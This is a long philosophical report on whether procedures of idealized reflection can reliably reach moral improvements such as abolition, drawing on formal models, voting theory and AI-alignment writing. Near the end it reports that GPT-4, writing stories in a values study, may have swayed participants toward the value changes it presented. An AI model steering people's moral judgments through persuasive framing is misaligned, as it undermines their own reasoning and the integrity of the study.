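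There can also be more than one best state. In one of the four examples, two principles that contradict each other explain the starting commitments equally well. The sentences in the model have no content, but they could be about the planter's estate:

| Starting commitment | "People own their own labour" | "Only the law settles who owns what" |
|---|---|---|
| An apprentice may leave a cruel master | Implies it | Says nothing |
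| An enslaved man may run away | Implies it | Denies it |
| Nobody may steal a hired man's wages | Implies it | Implies it |
| An owner may bring a runaway back by force | Denies it | Implies it |
| A man must pay a tax he thinks unfair | Says nothing | Implies it |

The planter starts by accepting all five commitments. In one of the two best states, he decides that people own their own labour, denies that owners may recapture runaways, and no longer has a view about the tax. In the other, he decides that only the law settles who owns what, denies that an enslaved man may run away, and no longer has a view about the apprentice. With the weights used in the simulations, both states score about 0.99 out of 1. A random choice between equally good theories at the first step determines which state he reaches.

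In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe step by step, he would first adopt the principle about law and a separate principle to protect the apprentice. He would then drop the separate principle because a theory with one principle is simpler. Finally, he would drop the commitment itself because his theory no longer supports it, and the apprentice would lose his protection even though no one had given a reason against it.

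The model's score measures fit, simplicity and closeness to the starting point. By that measure, a planter who ends up defending recapture has made as much progress as one who ends up condemning it. The model is supposed to represent reflective equilibrium, not moral truth, so this isn't a fault in it. But someone who relies on the method to capture abolition as moral progress needs another way to choose between the two conclusions.

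Whoever designs a procedure would also have to choose the weights. Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, and Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on how much weight faithfulness gets. They leave open whether the method dictates the weights, the weights vary with the topic, or each person may choose them. If each person may choose, two people could start with the same commitments, follow the method perfectly, and adopt different values because one cares more about simplicity.

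### Do people who reflect separately come to agree?

In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the model and some variants over a much wider range of settings. Researchers have also used the model to study agreement directly, with 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments about seven sentences. They counted only the best-scoring states in which theory and commitments matched perfectly. Of the starting points that led to any such state, about 77% led to exactly one. When two people started from different commitments and each had exactly one such state, they reached the same one only about 27% of the time.

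Reflection still made people's commitments more compatible overall. The share of pairs whose commitments could all be true at once rose from 7% before reflection to 31% after it, although about one in six of the pairs who began with compatible commitments ended with incompatible ones. In a smaller experiment with 30 sets of arguments, a typical set had about 870 starting points that led to a perfect match, but only 22 different end states. So reflection narrowed the range of positions, but across those end states, for every sentence on the list, at least one person ended up accepting it and at least one accepting its negation.

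We can't infer from these figures how often real people would agree. The simulated people started with random commitments, whereas almost all real people start out opposed to gratuitous cruelty. But a real moral question involves far more than seven sentences, so more ties are possible. The simulated people also never talked to one another.

*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter 2023) presents a different model, in which people discover cases one at a time. Each case has a list of features that are either present or absent. A principle consists of a central example and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When someone's intuition about a new case conflicts with their principle, they can ignore the intuition, put off the case, move the central example, or change the limit.

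Suppose two people are deciding which working arrangements are acceptable, and they consider whether the worker is paid, is free to leave, agreed to the work, and is treated kindly. Their central example is an ordinary hard job, which has the first three features but not kindness. They accept any arrangement that differs from it in at most one feature. Then they consider a hospital volunteer, who is unpaid but has the other three features. The volunteer's arrangement differs from the hard job in two ways, so their principle excludes it, although both feel that it is fine.

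One of them changes the central example to a good job with all four features. The other keeps the harsh treatment and removes the pay. Each has made the smallest change that makes the volunteer's case acceptable under the principle. They started with the same principle and the same intuition about the volunteer, but they now disagree about a bonded labourer who once agreed to the work and is unpaid, badly treated and unable to leave. The first person rejects the arrangement and the second accepts it.

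In their simulations, Baumgaertner and Lassiter found that people left to themselves tend to diverge. Giving them the same starting principles, the same intuitions and the same ways of handling conflicts helps, but doesn't guarantee agreement. The model probably increases the divergence by never letting people change their minds about a case once they have accepted or rejected it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose this simplification to make it easier for each person to reach an equilibrium. Without this restriction, the second person in the example could look at the bonded labourer and realise that their new principle was a mistake.

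Baumgaertner and Lassiter suggest that real communities probably reach agreement because people influence one another. That is plausible, and it favours procedures such as Kitcher's conversation or the long reflection over a solitary thinker. But agreement within one run doesn't show that another run would reach the same result. A village may agree because everyone listened to the same persuasive schoolteacher, and with a different teacher it might have agreed on something else. Discussion supports the capture claim only if it leads different communities to the same improvements.

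### Would the differences disappear with enough reflection?

Defenders of reflection can hope that all these differences come from stopping too early, and that every reasonable run would end up in much the same place given enough time, information and checking. Carlsmith accepts that this is possible. But "enough reflection" still means more of some particular process, so the different processes would have to converge too. He guesses that different thinkers would disagree a lot, and that where one person ends up would depend a fair amount on where they began.

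A moral realist has more reason than an anti-realist to hope that different runs would reach the same values. Two people who count the same pile of coins in different orders should get the same total, because they can check their counts against the pile. If there are moral facts that people can detect, people in different runs could use them to correct their mistakes in the same way. Without such facts, the runs would need something else in common, such as human nature or the problems of living together. Those may produce a good deal of agreement, but it is less clear that they would produce agreement about everything.

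*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues against relying on convergence. They think it unlikely that most people would both come to know what is good and be motivated to pursue it. People today agree on many practical aims partly because almost everyone needs things like food, health and safety, whatever else they want. Once a very rich society had met those needs, people's remaining goals might be quite different from one another. If there are no moral facts, people who reflect from different starting points have little reason to end up with the same goals. If there are moral facts, some people might learn them and not care, though this matters less for the capture claim because they would still have reached the right beliefs.

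Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in compromise. If one group wants to preserve Earth's wilderness and another wants to build flourishing societies around distant stars, both can get nearly everything they want without agreeing about what matters most. But a bargain depends on what each side can offer or threaten. If planters and abolitionists had compromised in 1750, the enslaved people would probably have done badly, because they had almost nothing to bargain with. Compromise may be a good way to live with the results of different runs, but it doesn't show which result contains the improvement.

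Some people think it makes sense to bet on convergence anyway, because someone who refuses to reflect misses something important if the runs would agree, and someone who reflects loses nothing if they wouldn't. Gloor disagrees that there is nothing to lose. A woman who has devoted her life to reducing suffering could lose a conviction she thinks worth fighting for and get a fairly arbitrary replacement. He therefore thinks the bet makes most sense for people whose values are still largely unformed. He seems right about the woman, but the same argument would also give the planter a reason not to reflect on his belief in slavery.

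### What nearly all the runs would agree on

The capture claim doesn't require every run to agree about everything. Suppose 100 runs of a procedure start with the planter. If all 100 reject slavery, 60 want to protect wild places even at great sacrifice, and 40 think that future people matter as much as present ones, then the procedure reliably reaches only the first conclusion. Whether it has missed an improvement depends on whether either of the other two conclusions is an improvement.

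Carlsmith thinks some agreement of this kind is likely. Few of his idealized selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats, however much they disagreed about things that only galaxy Joe understands. If they all reject a plan, he has good reason to reject it too. Similarly, people can agree that a voting system is terrible without agreeing on which one is best.

This is a strong reply to the idea that path dependence makes reflection useless, but it helps less with the capture claim. First, torturing cats is already a mistake by almost everyone's present standards, whereas the capture claim also covers improvements that hardly anyone has thought of, and those may be the most sensitive to which book a person reads first. Second, slavery was a harder case in 1750 than the brick-eating is. The planter might reach abolition in 70 runs out of 100, which would be encouraging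 but well short of reliable.

One could take a vote among the runs, but the result would depend on which runs take part, as with the parliament of simulated selves. If the planter hears from other planters first in most runs, the vote may favor slavery. Different voting rules can also pick different winners from the same ballots, and a designer would have to choose a rule without knowing which result was better.

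### Letting the actual person choose

A subjectivist can accept that a person has many ideal selves and let the actual person choose among them. Suppose a woman cares about her health, her friends, interesting work and, above all, the environment. One fully informed version of her becomes a marine biologist, another a banker who invests in clean energy, and a third a terrorist who blows up power stations. Each has a coherent set of values that grew out of hers. On this proposal, she would choose one ideal self if she could survey them all, and she should do whatever that self would want her to do. The chosen self acts like a trustee, using its better judgment on her behalf.

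The obvious objection is that the woman's own judgment was what needed improving. Defenders answer that idealization has already removed the options that depended on false beliefs or confused thinking, so her choice only has to settle what reason leaves open. They also think she is more likely to be moved by an ideal she has chosen than by the result of a complicated vote among her possible selves.

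This seems quite a sensible way to choose between marine biology and clean energy. People already do something similar when they pick a role model or turn down a job because of the kind of person it would make them. But it works badly for the planter. If one of his ideal selves frees everybody on the estate and another runs it more efficiently, the planter chooses between them as he is in 1750, and he may well prefer the second. The proposal gives the subjectivist a definite answer, but only by relying on the judgment that reflection was supposed to correct.

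Carlsmith goes further and denies that any ideal self has authority over a person unless the person grants it. A friend of his was distressed at the thought that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, and the parts of him that led to it. If he would become Voldemort under certain conditions, that is one more fact about him, and he has to decide how to respond to it. Asking an idealized self which idealization to trust would only raise the question of whether to trust that self.

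Carlsmith calls this an *active* view of ethics, in contrast to a *passive* one on which people try to match a standard that already exists. He thinks subjectivists often slip into the passive view by giving up moral facts but then treating "what I would value after ideal reflection" as if it were one. He compares his alternative to existentialism because it says that people partly create who they are through their choices, including the choices they make before they know all the facts. He admits that he hasn't fully worked out this view.

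He still finds idealized selves useful as advisors. He sometimes imagines a ghost version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time, look closely at other people's lives, and see how things would have gone if he had acted differently. He trusts it partly because it isn't much cleverer than he is. If the ghost made copies of itself and founded a civilisation, he would defer to that civilisation at first, but less confidently as it became harder to understand. He thinks that at some point, deciding whether it had gone wrong would be more like creating an answer than discovering one.

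This fits how people experience some large decisions, such as whether to have children or join a religious order. But if the planter's better values depend partly on a choice that his earlier values don't settle, nobody could have worked them out by running a procedure on the earlier ones, which is a problem for the capture claim. A designer could make the choice a final step in the procedure, as Gloor does by letting the deliberator decide when to stop and what to endorse. The procedure would then return whatever the planter chose, and on Carlsmith's view ideal reflection would not require him to choose abolition.

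## Can a procedure add what it lacks and correct its own rules?

Defenders of reflection have answered several objections by adding to the procedure. Deliberators who lack a concept can coin one, those who lack an experience can live through it in a simulation, and those who have never listened to the people they harm can include them in the deliberation. This suggests a general reply to critics. A designer can build into the procedure whatever has caused moral progress in the past, whether experience, dissent or conflict across a whole society. If the designer forgets something, the deliberators can notice, choose a better procedure and switch to it.

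If this is right, critics can't defeat the capture claim just by naming one more source of progress.

### Putting the missing source inside

Carlsmith's civilisation of ghosts is about as inclusive as a procedure could be. Its members live outside the world and can use any technology. They can bring in any human who has lived or might have lived, create new kinds of creature, or try out changes to their own minds while many other ghosts watch for signs of trouble. When they have done as much of this as they want, they report what they value.

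It is hard to think of a source of moral progress that this civilisation of ghosts could not include. If Condorcet needed to meet enslaved people who could answer him as equals, the ghosts could arrange it, and they could stage a mass campaign if Britain needed one. But Carlsmith doesn't treat the ghosts as a definite standard of value, partly because two such civilisations might start out almost alike and end up very different.

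Suppose a designer in 1750 wants to improve the planter's values by simulating the British Empire, including its petitions, boycotts and rebellions. The designer has to choose when the simulation ends. If it follows real history and stops in 1780, it returns the values of a society in which most people assumed nobody could change the slave trade. If it stops in 1840, it returns those of a society that had abolished slavery. A simulation of France could stop in 1795, just after the first abolition, or in 1803, just after Napoleon reversed it. The designer also has to choose whose values count as the result. In 1800, a majority of Members of Parliament and a majority of everyone in the empire might give different answers about slavery.

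Each added source of progress brings choices like these. Even ten yes-or-no choices produce 1,024 possible procedures. One of them would very probably lead the planter to reject slavery, but this illustrates only the weak claim that every improvement has some procedure that reaches it. The capture claim requires the designer to pick one of the 1,024 in advance.

Repairing a procedure after each failure doesn't close this gap. Suppose there is an endless list of moral improvements, and procedure *p*₁ captures only the first. Its defender adds something to make *p*₂, which captures the first two, then *p*₃, which captures the first three, and so on. The series eventually captures any given improvement on the list, but no single procedure in it captures them all.

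A defender could try to include everything at once, with an instruction to use any source of moral insight that would help. But "would help" smuggles "better" into the instruction. Without those words, the instruction admits the bliss machine and the egoist novel along with the abolitionist campaign. Including everything also makes the capture claim nearly empty. If the Haitian Revolution and every other struggle count as part of reflection, then "reflection led to abolition" means only that abolition happened.

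A reader of Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction* favours giving society a long time to deliberate, with many different people correcting one another, but warns that this is "just another reflection process" and could still end in values that people's idealized selves would find terrible. The reader therefore suggests not pursuing any one set of values too hard. The reader also considers a bolder rule, which would hold future people to values that humanity accepts in 2026, but recognises that past civilisations could have used the same rule to make wives obey their husbands forever.

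A better version of the defenders' reply would set a rule in advance for making additions. For example, whenever a participant says that something is missing, the others must try it for a while and then decide whether to keep it. Someone could have written this rule in 1750, and it doesn't mention any particular improvement. But the outcome then depends on how well the participants judge what they have tried.

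### Small steps

In a 2021 comment on Carlsmith's essay about idealization, Christiano defended letting deliberators improve their own procedure. He thinks asking what an idealized version of oneself would judge good is a useful rule of thumb, though it doesn't work as a definition of goodness. People facing a catastrophe or fierce competition can often trust a version of themselves without those pressures, particularly to work out how to idealize further. Christiano doesn't want to accept just any procedure that approves of itself, and he hopes to avoid doing so by taking "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next".

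The planter may be unable to judge a society of equals, but he can probably see that he would think better if he slept properly and his overseer stopped lying to him. After a few months of honest reports, he might realise that he has only ever discussed slavery with other planters. He could then choose to hear from someone else, and choose the next step after that conversation has changed him. Nobody has to know at the start where this leads, so the designer doesn't have to put the right answer into the instructions.

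Christiano himself expects the simple version to lose its value quickly, once people have fixed whatever is most obviously broken and urgent. He thinks they will then have to decide which further idealizations are best, and eventually answer the hard moral questions directly. He also thinks that even the simple steps depend on value judgments. So his comment supports starting with small steps, but not the claim that they lead to every improvement.

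The planter's case suggests the value judgments may come in very early. He may think a slave revolt is the most urgent threat to his peace of mind. A procedure that began by removing this threat would make him calmer, but it would also remove one of the few things that might make him reconsider.

### Approval is easy to get

Christiano's warning about procedures that approve of themselves responds to the argument in Carlsmith's essay that asking an idealized self which idealization to trust is circular. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would select.

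One might try to break the circle with a *self-ratifying* procedure, one whose output endorses that same procedure. Carlsmith objects that far too many procedures pass this test. Suppose the planter spends five years reading only defences of slavery, and comes out convinced that slavery is a noble institution and grateful for the reading. If he had spent those years living with field workers, he might have come out an abolitionist and been just as grateful, so that procedure would ratify itself too. Even brainwashing him to care only about paperclips could pass the test, because it could leave him grateful too.

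A good procedure might also fail to ratify itself. Yudkowsky designed coherent extrapolated volition so that it could replace itself, and a beginner's course in ethics may teach its students to look for a better course. So self-ratification is neither enough to make a procedure good nor clearly necessary for it.

The alternative is to rely on people's present views about how they should reflect. Carlsmith objects that people may be as torn about how to reflect as about what to value, and that if both are just attitudes they happen to have, it isn't clear why one should control the other. He also objects that this would put their views about method beyond criticism, although people sometimes reject a method because of where it leads. A woman who learns that her preferred way of reflecting would make her indifferent to her children can reasonably doubt the method for that reason. But the planter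 can give the same kind of reason for doubting any method that would make him lose his estate.

### Seven steps from altruism to a dead world

A series of steps can lead to an awful outcome even if the person taking them approves of each one. In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013) uses seven versions of himself to explain why he doesn't trust even his own extrapolated volition. Each version changes his values for a reason he accepts, and the last one sets out to destroy all life. The planter's steps below are a similar example, invented for this report.

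| Version | Armstrong | The planter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wants to care more about other people | Wants to be a kinder master |
| 2 | Becomes perfectly altruistic towards people and cares more about animals | Stops the floggings and starts talking to his workers |
| 3 | Sees no good reason to rank people above animals, so cares equally about all sentient creatures | Finds them cleverer than he expected, so teaches them to read |
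| 4 | Can't say exactly what sentience is, so cares about all living things | Finds that they work as well as his clerks, so pays them wages |
| 5 | Can't say exactly what life is, so values everything worthwhile, including art | Can't see why he should own people he pays, so frees them |
| 6 | Thinks there may be beauty in anything, so values everything | Wants them to vote and sit on juries |
| 7 | Sees animals eating one another and destroying valuable rocks, so tries to end all life and preserve what remains | Is delighted when his granddaughter marries one of them |

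Armstrong claims only that his values could change like this, not that they would. He sees no reason to accept the seventh version just because it developed from the first, since he is fairly sure that torture could also make him accept any values. If his present and extrapolated values conflict badly, he wants the present ones to take priority.

The first planter would be as horrified by the seventh as Armstrong is by his. This is a problem for any rule based only on which versions approve of which. If each version needs only the approval of the one before, both men reach their final versions. If the first version can veto the final one, Armstrong avoids destroying the world, but the planter keeps his slaves. One of Armstrong's readers saw that such a veto would keep racists from ever changing, and suggested a compromise that allows only two or three steps at a time. But after three steps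 the planter still owns slaves, although he pays them wages.

Gloor replied that the first Armstrong has no right to a vote on the final values until he has gone through the arguments himself. He compared Armstrong to an eighteenth-century white man who opposes rights for black people because women might want rights next. Gloor agreed that Armstrong's sequence goes wrong somewhere, but he based this on the reasoning at each step, not on how strange the conclusion is.

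This is the best reply to Armstrong, because some of his steps are bad arguments. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, but some men are clearly bald. Similarly, an unclear boundary around sentience doesn't show that a dog and a cabbage matter equally. Another reader noticed that the fifth Armstrong decides to value everything worthwhile, which doesn't help him identify what is worthwhile. A more intelligent Armstrong should catch such mistakes, and the planter's steps seem to survive the same scrutiny better.

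So the deliberators need to check the reasons for each step as well as who approves of it, and the designer needs some account of what makes a reason good. Yudkowsky joked about how hard it would be to give one by imagining that he showed Armstrong's story to a young AI as an example of how extrapolation shouldn't work. The AI asks which step was the first mistake and what general rule forbids it. In another reader's continuation, the human isn't clever enough to answer and asks the AI to make him a little cleverer. The AI agrees and asks for a general rule for deciding which upgrades are safe.

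Armstrong also suggested starting the process from many different values and examining where it ends. If almost all starting points lead to a few end points, he said, the process determines the result more than people's initial values do. A reader replied that this might equally mean there is an objective morality. Since either explanation is possible, agreement wouldn't by itself show that the deliberators had corrected their mistakes.

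### Does the checking ever end?

Checking each step also raises the question of who checks the checkers. Carlsmith imagines defining his values as whatever ten copies of himself would want after a thousand years of thought, provided that another ten copies had spent a thousand years approving each step. He then wonders why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, a billion years, or another level of approval. To him, this feels like a game of naming the largest number. The copies can never proceed, because another group of supervisors can always be added.

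He says this is a problem for someone who holds that the output of the process *makes* values right, because wherever they stop, a more thorough process might have given another answer. It isn't a problem for someone who just wants advice from a process that is better than their present judgment, because they can stop when more checking no longer seems worth the trouble.

But an endless series of checks can have a definite result. The economist Philip Trammell has proved this for a person who is uncertain how to make decisions under uncertainty, uncertain how to deal with *that* uncertainty, and so on without end.

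For example, suppose a woman considers a reform that has an even chance of doing one unit of good or none. She gives 50% credence to a theory that values a gamble at its average outcome, here 0.5. She gives the other 50% to a more cautious theory that values it at the midpoint between the average and the worst outcome, here 0.25. Now she is uncertain whether the reform is worth 0.5 or 0.25, so she applies both theories to those two numbers, and then to the two results.

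| Level | Average theory | Cautious theory | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.313 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.016 |
| Limit | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size at each level. She never becomes certain which theory is right, but the regress still converges to a value of 1/3.

Trammell assumes that all the theories measure value on one common numerical scale. His theorem says that every act in a finite set gets a definite value under these conditions:

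- The person gives credence to only finitely many theories.
- Each theory gives an answer in every case.
- Slight changes in the values a theory works from lead to only slight changes in its answers.
- The correct theory is the same at every level.
- The person accepts a *dominance principle*. If every value they consider possible for an act at some level is at least *x*, and one is higher than *x*, they must value the act at more than *x*. The same holds in the other direction.

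A second theorem drops the conditions about slight changes and about having the same correct theory at every level. It instead requires the series of levels to continue beyond all the finite ones, into the transfinite ordinals, with finitely many theories at each level.

The dominance principle excludes theories that Trammell calls "stubborn", such as one that values every gamble at its worst outcome. Even a little credence in such a theory can determine the result. Suppose an act has a 99% chance of doing one unit of good and a 1% chance of doing nothing, and the woman gives the worst-outcome theory 1% credence at every level. The average theory then values the act at 0.99, then 0.99², then 0.99³, and so on towards zero. After 917 levels, she ranks it below an act that is certain to do 0.0001 units of good. If she also gives some credence to an equally stubborn theory that values every gamble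 at its best outcome, the range of values never shrinks.

Trammell admits that he can't fully rule out stubborn theories. But his result answers the objection that uncertainty at every level must leave a person with no answer. It gives less support to the idea that checking corrects people's starting views. In the reform example, a woman who begins with 90% credence in the average theory ends with a value of about 0.45, and one who begins with 10% ends with about 0.26. However many levels they go through, neither thinks of a new theory, and they choose differently if the alternative is certain to do 0.4 units of good.

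### Voting rules that choose themselves

When a group reflects together, its members may also have to vote on which voting rule to use. Economists have studied when a rule would survive such a vote, and the answer depends heavily on what "survive" means.

Suppose a nine-member colonial assembly must choose between keeping slavery, gradual emancipation, and immediate emancipation. Four members rank the options in that order. Three prefer gradual emancipation, then immediate emancipation, then keeping slavery. Two prefer immediate emancipation, then gradual emancipation, then keeping slavery. If the option with the most first choices wins, slavery stays, with four votes. If there is a run-off between the top two, the supporters of immediate emancipation switch to gradual emancipation, which wins by five votes to four.

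Now the assembly uses its most-votes rule to choose between the two rules. The five members who want some kind of emancipation prefer the run-off because they prefer its result, so the most-votes rule loses by five to four. *Self-selective social choice functions* describes a rule that selects another rule over itself as inconsistent by its own rationale.

Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, asked which voting rules always select themselves when used to choose among rules, whatever the voters' preferences and whatever rival rules are available. He considered rules that are *unanimous* (they select any option everyone likes best) and *neutral* (they treat all options alike). He proved that such a rule always selects itself if and only if it is dictatorial, so that one particular voter always gets their way. A dictator has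 no reason to choose another rule, because none could give them a better result.

This result is a problem for anyone who wants a group's procedure to be justified by winning every vote on procedures, because the only rule that passes lets one person, such as the planter, decide everything. *Self-selective social choice functions* also considers a society whose constitution rules out inefficient voting rules beforehand. A rule can select itself more easily when it has fewer rivals, but someone has to write the constitution. Koray's theorem applies to voters with fixed preferences, whereas people who reflect together may change one another's minds before they vote, so it doesn't show that collective reflection must fail or become a dictatorship.

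Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, propose a weaker requirement. In their model, a voting rule is a number *s*, and a change passes if at least *s* voters support it. A rule is *self-stable* if fewer than *s* voters would prefer any one alternative rule. The current rule stays in force unless enough people vote to replace it, so it doesn't have to win against its rivals.

Suppose that five of nine voters prefer a simple majority rule, which requires five votes, and four prefer a two-thirds rule, which requires six. If those are the only rules anyone proposes, both are self-stable:

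| Rule in force | Votes needed for a change | Voters who want the other rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 5 | 4 | Stays |
| Two-thirds | 6 | 5 | Stays |

The same nine people would therefore keep whichever rule they started with. The two-thirds rule would survive even though most of them want to drop it. More time wouldn't remove this path dependence unless somebody changed their mind.

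A constitution can also have one rule for ordinary decisions and another for changing that rule. Barbera and Jackson give the example of California, where school bonds needed a two-thirds majority but voters could amend that requirement by a simple majority. In 2000, 53.4% of voters backed lowering it to 55%. Barbera and Jackson prove that every society in their model has a self-stable constitution of this kind. But some societies have no self-stable constitution that uses a single rule for both purposes.

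They say they are trying to identify only which constitutions can last, not which are better. Their model also takes the set of voters as given. If only landowners can vote in the planter's colony, only they can vote on changing the voting rules, and the people who work their land have no chance to object. A rule may therefore be stable because everyone who would want to change it is excluded from voting.

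### When more time doesn't help

A procedure that corrects itself depends on people who can recognise a correction. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai doubts that people are good enough at this. He thinks they are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and don't realise how bad they are. They compete for status and are easily led astray by flattery, hero worship and plausible arguments. They also don't understand what philosophy is, so they don't know how to get better at it. Dai thinks the idea of a long reflection wrongly suggests that humanity's main problem is too little time to think. He concludes that people aren't yet fit to build very powerful AI systems or to serve as the standard for what such systems should value.

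If Dai is right, handing over to a better procedure may fail at the first step. People who overrate their own judgment will probably stop too early, and people who can't tell a good argument from an impressive one may hand over to whoever impresses them. He has also said that someone who deliberates alone is highly likely to get stuck or go wrong, and that groups often do too. Humanity seems to make progress over very long periods, but he thinks the process is fragile and that nobody knows how to preserve it reliably or reproduce it in an artificial setting.

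Some of the flaws on Dai's list are disputable. He includes the lack of a workable moral theory, but one reader objects that this treats morality as a research problem with a correct solution, when it may just be a set of rules that helped groups survive. But the other flaws would still matter to an anti-realist, since people can be flattered or bullied out of values they would otherwise have kept.

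Another reader of Dai's essay compares reflection to factoring an enormous number. Someone might spend a century on it with the best method they know and still miss a factor. If a stranger suggests one, they can check it by dividing. But if the stranger hypnotises them into believing that the answer is 2 × 2, they will be sure they have learned something. A further reader objects that values, unlike factors, may not be settled before anyone reflects. The objection to the comparison is fair, but it makes self-correction look harder, because a mathematician who suspects hypnosis can multiply 2 by 2, and it isn't clear how someone could test a change in their values.

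Dai has some hope for his long self-correction, because people have somehow made progress on these flaws before and may continue to if nobody gains the power to end the process for good. Ord replied that he sees the long reflection and the long self-correction as parts of the same thing. He pointed to three thousand years of moral improvement through philosophy, politics, religion and civil society, and he would ideally allow thousands more. He thinks people should get there eventually if they remove the traps they could get stuck in.

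Dai answered that the process could go wrong early, before people have corrected the flaws that make them prone to traps. They might settle permanently on the wrong values, or end the reflection too soon because they are all overconfident. Ord expects the traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

Whether more time helps depends on what kind of mistakes people make. Suppose a society has a 1% chance each year of adopting a serious moral error, and a 10% chance each year of correcting it. In the long run it will be in error only about 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10) ≈ 9% of the time. But suppose it also has a 0.1% chance each year of making a mistake that destroys its ability to correct mistakes, perhaps by silencing all critics for good. Its chance of avoiding this for 1,000 years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%, and for 5,000 years it is less than 1%. The numbers are invented, but they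 show why Ord wants to remove such traps before the reflection begins, and why Dai worries that flawed people won't find them all.

Ord is also wary of giving the long reflection a formal structure, because formal rules could make people more likely to get stuck. He worries less than Dai about a bad start partly because he doesn't want anyone to set up such a structure. Avoiding one may well be wise for a civilisation, but it leaves defenders of the capture claim without the single procedure they need.

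## Do richer formal models express improvements that reflection cannot?

Some critics object that the formalism, a procedure that takes in one set of values and returns another, may be too simple to represent how people's values improve. Since 2020, AI researchers have proposed several richer models, mostly to help AI systems cope with people whose values change. The capture claim would be false if one of these models could express an improvement that no reflection procedure could return.

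A model can express a moral improvement either by merely representing the new values or by also identifying them as better. If a model includes abolitionist values among those the planter might come to hold, but doesn't count them as better, it doesn't show that reflection misses anything. If it does identify them as better, using a rule that someone has written down, then anyone could run the model on the planter and get the improvement. The model would then be a reflection procedure, or close to one, and its success would support the capture claim. So it matters a great deal how each model determines that one set of values is better than another.

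### Values that don't fit on one scale

Christiano's 2012 deliberator had to return a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences leave out the "thick semantic content" of human values, and that a utility function doesn't account for the possibility that some values are *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale measures them all.

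Philosophers call a moral word *thick* if it both describes and evaluates. Calling a flogging cruel explains what is wrong with it, whereas calling it bad only condemns it. A ranking of outcomes is thin, like the word "bad", because it leaves out the reasons for the ranking. Suppose two planters rank freeing their workers above keeping them, one because he now finds ownership degrading and the other because he fears a revolt. Their rankings match, but only the first planter's values have improved.

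A defender of preferences can correctly reply that the two men would disagree if nobody had reason to fear a revolt, so a complete ranking of every possible situation would tell them apart. But the ranking still wouldn't contain the first man's reason, which he would need to persuade a third planter.

Incommensurability is a more technical difficulty. Suppose a woman can't decide whether to become a nurse or a violinist. If both careers had the same utility, a slightly better salary for nurses would settle the matter, because

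*u*(nurse with a raise) > *u*(nurse) = *u*(violinist).

But she is still undecided after hearing about the raise. No pair of numbers represents her attitude, unless she is just unsure which number is higher. A richer model can represent her with several utility functions, so that she prefers one career only if all of them rank it higher.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, propose using what they call thick models of value to align institutions as well as AI systems. Such models would improve a procedure that otherwise had to return a utility function. They matter less for Gloor's deliberator, who can state values in any precise format, or for HCH, which can answer in ordinary sentences. A thicker format helps people report an improvement but doesn't lead them to make one. The planter, for example, already has a rich vocabulary of honour, insolence and ingratitude,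 and uses much of it to defend slavery.

### A map of wiser values

Edelman had already worked with two colleagues on a way to record both values and improvements in them. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in treating values as criteria that people use to make choices and that aren't merely a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant where they can reconnect with an old friend might check that it is open and that it allows an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion is a value.

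A *values card* describes a value by listing what a person pays attention to when choosing by it. A word such as "honesty" can lead to several cards, because one person who values honesty may pay attention to how strong the evidence is and another to whether their words feel true to themselves.

A *moral graph* connects the cards with arrows. An arrow from card A to card B means that most people asked judged B to be wiser than A in a particular context. "Wiser" here means that someone who learns to choose by B no longer needs A in that context, because B clarifies what was important about A or balances it with other values. For example, a parent who values obedience might realise that what mattered was keeping the child safe.

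Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant considered how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent asking what to do about a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed participants about their own choices and turned the answers into values cards. GPT-4 also wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether those people had become wiser.

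The process typically took 15 minutes, and 97% of participants produced a card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and the judgments formed only one small loop. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and about the same share thought their own value ended up in a fair position.

Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm first developed to rank web pages, to find the wisest values. A value gets a high score if arrows lead to it from other values with high scores. In the following invented graph for masters in 1750, the first two values each point to the third, and the third points to the fourth.

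| Value | Arrows leading to it | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|
| Be strict but predictable | 0 | 0.125 |
| Be generous | 0 | 0.125 |
| Care about the workers' welfare as much as your own | 2 | 0.338 |
| Let the workers run their own lives | 1 | 0.412 |

The fourth value has fewer arrows leading to it but wins because its one arrow comes from a value with a high score. Something similar happened in the abortion discussion. Women who had considered an abortion most often produced a card called "Informed Autonomy". It rose in the PageRank order as more judgments came in, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This is only one value, but it suggests that the method can give weight to relevant experience without anyone naming the experts beforehand.

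Each arrow in the graph records that people judged one value wiser than another, though, so the graph is only as good as those judgments. Suppose most participants thought that a master who cared about his workers would never let them run their own lives, because they would suffer. (Condorcet gave similar reasons for delaying emancipation.) If that value replaced the fourth one in the table, it would also score 0.412.

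GPT-4 may also have influenced the participants in this study. It wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. It would help to know how many participants would accept an equally well-written story about someone making the opposite change.

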